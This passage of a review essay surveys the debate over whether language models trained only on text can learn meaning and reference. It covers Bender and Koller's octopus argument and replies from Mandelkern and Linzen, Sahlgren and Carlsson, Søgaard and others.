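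Their main example is a logic student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which is wrong because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

Luke has said something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever best fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. So something other than Luke's beliefs must determine what the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think it is the name's history. Luke picked up the name from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This position is called *externalism*, because what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

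By contrast, if some ants happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be about Peano or anything else, because it would have no such history.

Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence that Luke read, and then writes what Luke wrote. Its training text has a history that leads back to Peano, whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring to Peano, since Luke has no experience of Peano either. Whether the model refers to him depends instead on whether it belongs, like Luke, to a *speech community*, the group of people whose shared use of the name connects it to Peano.

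Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open. The model takes part in conversation in mostly ordinary ways, which counts in its favour. But one might object that a member of the community must at least intend to use names as other members do. Mandelkern and Linzen think this can't require much conscious reflection, because small children use names successfully without thinking about communities or reference. Some philosophers, however, hold that any intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and a model may have neither.

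Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment similar to the octopus test. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it well. They expect most people to agree that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. Readers may find the example appealing partly because Izzy is human, and they readily credit him with intentions they would not grant to a model.

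Bender and Koller can accept much of this. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, the octopus argument is about whether a system can *learn* how words relate to meanings, while their own is about whether its words *have* that relation. O took the word "coconut" from A and B, so perhaps it refers to coconuts when he uses it too. He still couldn't recognise one, and premise 3, that form carries too little signal to learn meaning from, would still stand. But Bender and Koller also say that when O's reply to the catapult message satisfies A, she has supplied all the meaning herself, which is not quite right if O's words refer because of their history.

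Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that words can refer even if whatever produced them belongs to no community and has no intentions. If a page of a biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They think much of what language models write has meaning in this derivative way. This makes reference even easier to achieve, but also poor evidence of understanding, since nobody thinks the photocopier understands the biography. They find it harder to explain cases where a model seems to invent a name for something new, because such a name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from.

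### A divided field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked language-technology researchers in May and June 2022 whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents had also predicted the result, and their average guess was close, at 49%.

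The survey covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of those eligible. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought researchers should use the word, so some of the disagreement may be about the word rather than the models. In the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were overrepresented, so agreement across the whole field may have been somewhat lower.

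Agreement rose to 67% when the question was about models that also learn from other data, such as images. Only 36% thought that tests using text alone could measure how well a model understands language. So some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that no written test could show that it had.

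## Sahlgren and Carlsson: meaning and understanding are not one thing

The 2022 survey suggests that researchers disagree partly about what "understand" means. If so, it is not obvious what Bender and Koller's critics and supporters are disagreeing about. Sahlgren and Carlsson, two researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, had made this their main objection in February 2021. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, they argued that critics of language models treat language, meaning and understanding as single, uniform things. In September, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* published a revised version that drops some of the arguments and adds others.

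The singleton fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a word names one thing when it covers many loosely related things. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. He thought the same was true of the activities people call language. In both versions of the paper, Sahlgren and Carlsson apply this to what people do with words, such as naming objects, following instructions and negotiating. Nobody is good at all of these, and skill at each comes in degrees. In the September version, they add that a native speaker can be lost in a specialist shop, and conclude that one should ask to what extent, and in which way, a model understands.

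### Four ways to understand "door!"

The February version has the fullest example. Someone walks towards a door with a heavy load, looks at you and calls out "door!" Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish four kinds of understanding that you might have:

- **Structural:** you can use "door" coherently in sentences and replace it with similar words.
- **Referential:** you can picture a door or point to one.
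- **Social:** you can work out that the person wants help.
- **Performative:** you can open the door, or at least try to.

Someone who points at the door and answers "yes, it is" has referential understanding but has missed the request. Another person might take the load instead, misreading the request but still meeting the need. The September version leaves out this scene and the performative kind, and presents the other three kinds as a traditional distinction in linguistics and philosophy.

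In both versions, Sahlgren and Carlsson say that language models acquire structural understanding and that their designers intended this. If the training data include images, the structure covers images too, so a model can connect "door" with pictures of doors. They call this visual understanding but hesitate to call it referential.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also equate structural understanding with grasping conventional meaning. Bender and Koller would not accept this, because a learner cannot check a sentence against the world just by knowing which words can replace "door".

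### Is a working definition a fallacy?

Bender and Koller had expected the complaint that "meaning" does not mean what they say it means. They replied that theirs was a working definition, as general as they could make it, which captured the link between language and something outside language. They excluded definitions that relate sentences only to further structure, such as diagrams of how the parts of a sentence depend on one another. But they did not treat meaning as entirely uniform, since they distinguished conventional meaning from communicative intent and accepted that a learner with richer data could learn more "facets of meaning".

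In the September version, Sahlgren and Carlsson choose a better target. Bender and Koller accept that a model's internal representations capture similarities in meaning, but call these only a weak reflection of "actual meaning". Sahlgren and Carlsson deny that there is any such thing. They have a point, because choosing one definition for the sake of argument does not make the other kinds of meaning less real. But Bender and Koller can drop the phrase and still claim that text alone cannot teach the link between words and things outside language. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept part of this claim, agreeing that a purely textual model could not recognise a bear or carry out an instruction.

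Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, applies Gottlob Frege's 1892 distinction between two aspects of meaning, sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses, because they present it in different ways. Schüle argues that text-only models have no direct connection to what words refer to.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate in a similar way, separating inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world. Søgaard finds five established positions, including one held by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and adds a sixth.

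| What models have | Who holds this, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inferential semantics only | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Both kinds, with reference through internal structure that matches the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Both kinds, with reference through a chain of earlier speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Inferential semantics, with reference only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
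| Both kinds, with reference through internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard's present view |

Sahlgren and Carlsson's structural understanding is close to inferential semantics. Søgaard suspects that people in the first two rows largely agree that models draw inferences, which would be odd to deny, and differ over whether to call this syntax or semantics. This supports the diagnosis of a singleton fallacy, but only for that part of the dispute, because whether models also refer to things is a separate question. Søgaard's evidence that they do includes the fact that word vectors can be matched across languages and with images. He calls this weak reference because it connects words to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

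The positions that rely on outside causes are also in dispute. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally fixes what it refers to. Søgaard objects to making reference depend on feedback. On that view, if a model already converses so well that further training changes nothing in it, a copy that went through the training would refer to things and the original would not, although the two are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, but anyone who thinks reference depends on history already accepts that identical systems can differ in what they refer to, as with the two species of frog.

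### An octopus on the internet cable

The February version changes the octopus story. Sahlgren and Carlsson point out that an animal that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of communication, so they suppose instead that O processes the signals by reflex or because of its programming, which makes it simply a language model. They agree that such an O could not cope with the bear if it had learned only from A and B.

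They then connect O to a transatlantic internet cable and let it learn from the text in the world's web traffic for about 20 years. They ask whether it would be so unrealistic for this O to suggest a reasonably creative way to use sticks against a bear.

Bender and Koller had already said that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because O can listen to A and B for as long as he wants. But Sahlgren and Carlsson's O hears from a whole population, which adds variety as well as quantity. A and B might never mention bears, however long they talk, while somebody on the web has probably described fighting one off. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, shows that adding two more islanders would be enough. His C and D are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If O listened to them for long enough, he could give A good advice, although he would still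 have received only text.

Bender and Koller also argued that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. Søgaard points out that language models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they must find another way to predict it. Models now routinely give sensible replies to messages nobody has written before. This counts against premise 5, Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour. It does not refute their thesis about learning meaning, because an O that has read everything about bears has still never connected the word to a bear.

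Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, describes a situation much like that of the octopus on the internet cable. She asks her audience to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document with pictures or with writing in another language, and she asks whether they could learn Thai. They might notice common sequences and guess that these are grammatical elements, or find a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

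The library example clearly shows how far text can be from the world. But someone who found the grammatical elements would already have begun to gain structural understanding, and one person's failure is weak evidence that a system able to analyse every book at once would also fail. The translated book also resembles Dunietz's toehold, since a little outside knowledge might make a great deal of Thai understandable.

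Sahlgren and Carlsson proposed a similar thought experiment in February. They imagined a brain in a vat that remembers everything ever written about painting, bears and sticks, and then receives a body. They asked whether it would learn anything new by painting or by fighting a bear. They noted that this question leads to an old debate about Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. To avoid that debate, they again separated the senses of "understanding". In their view, text is enough for structural knowledge, but acting in the world also takes motor skills.

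Sahlgren and Carlsson nevertheless added that a language model could in principle acquire an understanding and mastery of language similar to a person's. Their own distinctions make this hard to defend for a text-only model, because a person's mastery normally includes the referential and social kinds too.

### Bears and expertise

In the September version, Sahlgren and Carlsson drop the internet cable and question what the bear scene tests. They point out that most people are not professional bear fighters, so B might have been no more helpful than O. They asked their colleagues the question, and the answers included "Throw the sticks at the bear" and "Do bears really live on islands?" They jokingly conclude that none of their colleagues understands natural language. They also think O could have given a meaningful reply by admitting that he had no idea.

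Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that Bender and Koller confuse missing expertise with missing modalities (kinds of input such as sight or touch). Anyone can lack experience of a topic, whatever senses they have. They make the same objection to the Java example, arguing that more text could supply the missing experience of what programs do. Bender and Koller would count some of that text, such as unit tests, as partial grounding.

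People had raised the objection about unhelpful humans in 2020. *To Dissect an Octopus* records Bender's answer that the argument is about what O's input lacks. Sahlgren and Carlsson are right that O's failure would not show why it failed. But their colleagues fail for a different reason from the one Bender and Koller propose for O. A colleague who asks whether bears live on islands doesn't help A, but could still tell a bear from a stick.

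Sahlgren and Carlsson ask for an argument that separates experience of a topic from the difference between form and meaning. Bender and Koller's paper contains one, which Sahlgren and Carlsson do not discuss. In it, a system learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. A tester then shows the system a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Almost any English speaker who can see the picture could answer without any expertise.

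The photograph test measures referential understanding, which Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that text-only models lack. So it supports Bender and Koller's thesis but doesn't rule out structural understanding as a kind of understanding. The later experiments in matching words to images without paired examples suggest that a system with a collection of text and a collection of images might do better than Bender and Koller expected.

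### Objections to communicative intent

In both versions, Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that the octopus story shows something about agency, since a language model only responds to prompts and the person who writes the prompt usually supplies the intent. But they doubt that intent belongs in a formal definition such as M ⊆ E × I.

Sahlgren and Carlsson think the concept of intent is too vague. They say it is unclear whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole turn in a conversation, and what would count as a turn in a novel. Speakers also may not be the best judges of their own intents, since people often protest that they did not mean something the way others took it. These problems make it hard to measure whether a system has recovered an intent, but they don't show that there is no intent to recover. Sahlgren and Carlsson also rely on the concept when they define social understanding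 as interpreting other people's intentions.

Sahlgren and Carlsson next try to show that Bender and Koller's definition leads to an absurd result. Their example is a simple chatbot, perhaps fully scripted, that phones a restaurant to book a table. It has a goal, and it sorts the replies it hears into a fixed list of intents. Under the definition, they argue, this chatbot would understand language more fully than a language model that performs almost as well as people on reading comprehension tests.

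The comparison is weaker than it looks. Bender and Koller tie intents to the world that speaker and hearer share, so a label such as "confirms booking" is not enough on its own. If the label is connected to real bookings, the chatbot may have learned a few pairs in M, and it is not absurd to say it understands those few things. Bender (2024) says in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* that artificial agents have at best a limited capacity for communicative intent and that some language systems have none. This is consistent with a chatbot understanding a little about bookings. Bender and Koller's thesis also does not cover systems trained on reading comprehension data.

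Sahlgren and Carlsson's last charge is that Bender and Koller's view risks creating a "Cartesian theatre", Daniel Dennett's name for the picture of the mind as a control room where an inner self watches the world and issues orders. They fear that intents would belong to this inner self, which would then turn them into words. They base this on Bender and Koller's remark that intents can concern a hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, but that was one of several examples. The first was a request to open a window, and others involved bank accounts and computer files. A speaker can want a window open without having an inner self who wants it. Bender and Koller's definition separates language from the world, but it doesn't require separating mind from matter.

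### Learning the effects of meaning

Sahlgren and Carlsson make their most direct attack on premise 3, that form carries too little signal, in both versions. If meanings affect what people write, a model can observe those effects and learn them. They argue that words must carry some trace of a speaker's meaning, or communication would be impossible. Zellig Harris made a similar argument in 1954, when he wrote that something "due to meaning" often turns out to follow a regularity in how words are distributed. Sahlgren and Carlsson add that what speakers intend depends heavily on convention, so it too should leave regular traces.

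Sahlgren and Carlsson find it ironic that Bender and Koller's view leads back to Harris. If meaning can't be reached through text, then someone who studies text can only describe the regularities that meaning leaves there. That was one of the original reasons for studying distributions.

Bender and Koller agree with much of this. They say whatever O learned reflects the islanders' intents. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender (2024) cites Harris and accepts that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but calls the result "nothing like understanding".

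The disagreement is about inferring causes from effects, since knowing an effect does not always reveal its cause. "Door!" can be a request to open a door, a warning about one, or an answer in a vocabulary lesson. If a later message reads "thanks, my hands were full", a learner can begin to tell these uses apart. A large archive contains many such clues. But the learner might still sort the uses perfectly without knowing what a door is, much like the reader of the umbrella diary.

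Successful communication does not show that the words contain everything needed to recover their meaning. Bender describes language as a rich source of cues to intent, and a hearer who already knows English can get far more from those cues than a learner starting from nothing. The distributional argument makes it plausible that text teaches a lot about how meanings are organised, but it does not explain how a learner connects those meanings to the world.

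### Two readings of "meaning is use"

The slogan "meaning is use" comes from Wittgenstein, who limited it to a large class of cases. Bender and Koller take "use" to mean people using language in the real world to convey intents to one another, not distribution in a collection of text. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* offers terms for this difference. "Context" is the world that people live in, and "co-text" is a word's relations to other text.

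Sahlgren and Carlsson respond only in the September version. They accept that Wittgenstein meant more than co-text, but call the point irrelevant to the distributional hypothesis. For Wittgenstein, people can communicate because they share a *form of life*, a common background of history, culture and activity. He wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that, on a strict reading, only another human could understand human language, and a computer could do so only if someone built an entire human inside it. They call this position defeatist.

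That is a reason to hope the strict reading is wrong, but it isn't evidence against it. It is also a little awkward for Sahlgren and Carlsson, who take family resemblance from Wittgenstein but reject the shared life in which he placed it.

Gubelmann offers a less demanding reading, on which words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them. Those norms leave patterns in text, and a language model may be able to infer the norms from the patterns. He thinks the success of recent models supports this view over theories that match words to objects. But some norms involve objects. Whether it is correct to say "this is a dog" while pointing depends on whether a dog is there, so a model could learn the norm from text and still be unable to apply it.

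### The intentional stance and the robot doorman

Sahlgren and Carlsson end both versions by questioning whether "real" understanding matters. They draw on Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. To predict what a piece of wood will do, it is enough to know its physical properties. For a chainsaw, it helps to know what the parts are for. For people and animals, it is usually easiest to consider what they want. People sometimes extend this to machines and complain that a chainsaw doesn't want to start, without thinking that it is conscious.

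Sahlgren and Carlsson expect people to describe complex language systems in the same way. They think "understanding" is a term for a system's complexity, not something added to it. If real understanding made no difference to behaviour, they argue, nobody would need to worry about its absence. In September they also extend Bender and Koller's point that A supplies the meaning of O's replies to communication with anyone. A also has to infer what B means. But Bender and Koller can answer that B has an intent, which A may get right or wrong, while there is no intent behind O's message about the catapult.

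The chainsaw example shows that a description can be convenient without being true. Bender and Koller had warned that people attribute understanding too readily, as users of the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA did. The argument that an undetectable difference doesn't matter is also stronger against Searle than against Bender and Koller, who expect the difference to become detectable eventually.

The February version illustrates the stance with a robot doorman. The robot has learned from text and images, has been further trained to recognise intents, and can open doors, carry packages and call the lift. When someone with a stack of boxes shouts "door!", it uses the sight of the boxes to classify the shout as a request for help, and opens the door. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it would be strange to deny that the robot understood on the grounds that it lacked a mapping from form to meaning.

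Most people would probably agree that the doorman understood, but the example does not count against Bender and Koller's argument. It has images, labelled intents and a body, all of which a text-only model lacks. It has also learned to connect utterances with what speakers want done in the world, which is a small part of M.

In both versions, Sahlgren and Carlsson place the burden of proof on the critics, who should say what people can do with language that a system with only structural understanding could not. They add that the failures of current models do not show what future models will be unable to do. Asking for such tests is fair, since Bender and Koller claim that something is impossible. Bender and Koller had already proposed several. GPT-3 passed the arithmetic test, while the photograph test still requires more than text. But Sahlgren and Carlsson's claim that a language model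 could match a person's mastery of language is also strong, and the lack of a known obstacle does not prove it.

Koller still defends a version of the impossibility claim. In the abstract of the talk *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) promises to argue that the way developers train large language models cannot, even in principle, lead to "human-level language understanding". This conflicts with Sahlgren and Carlsson's February claim but not with their more modest one, since a model could understand language in some ways without reaching human-level understanding.
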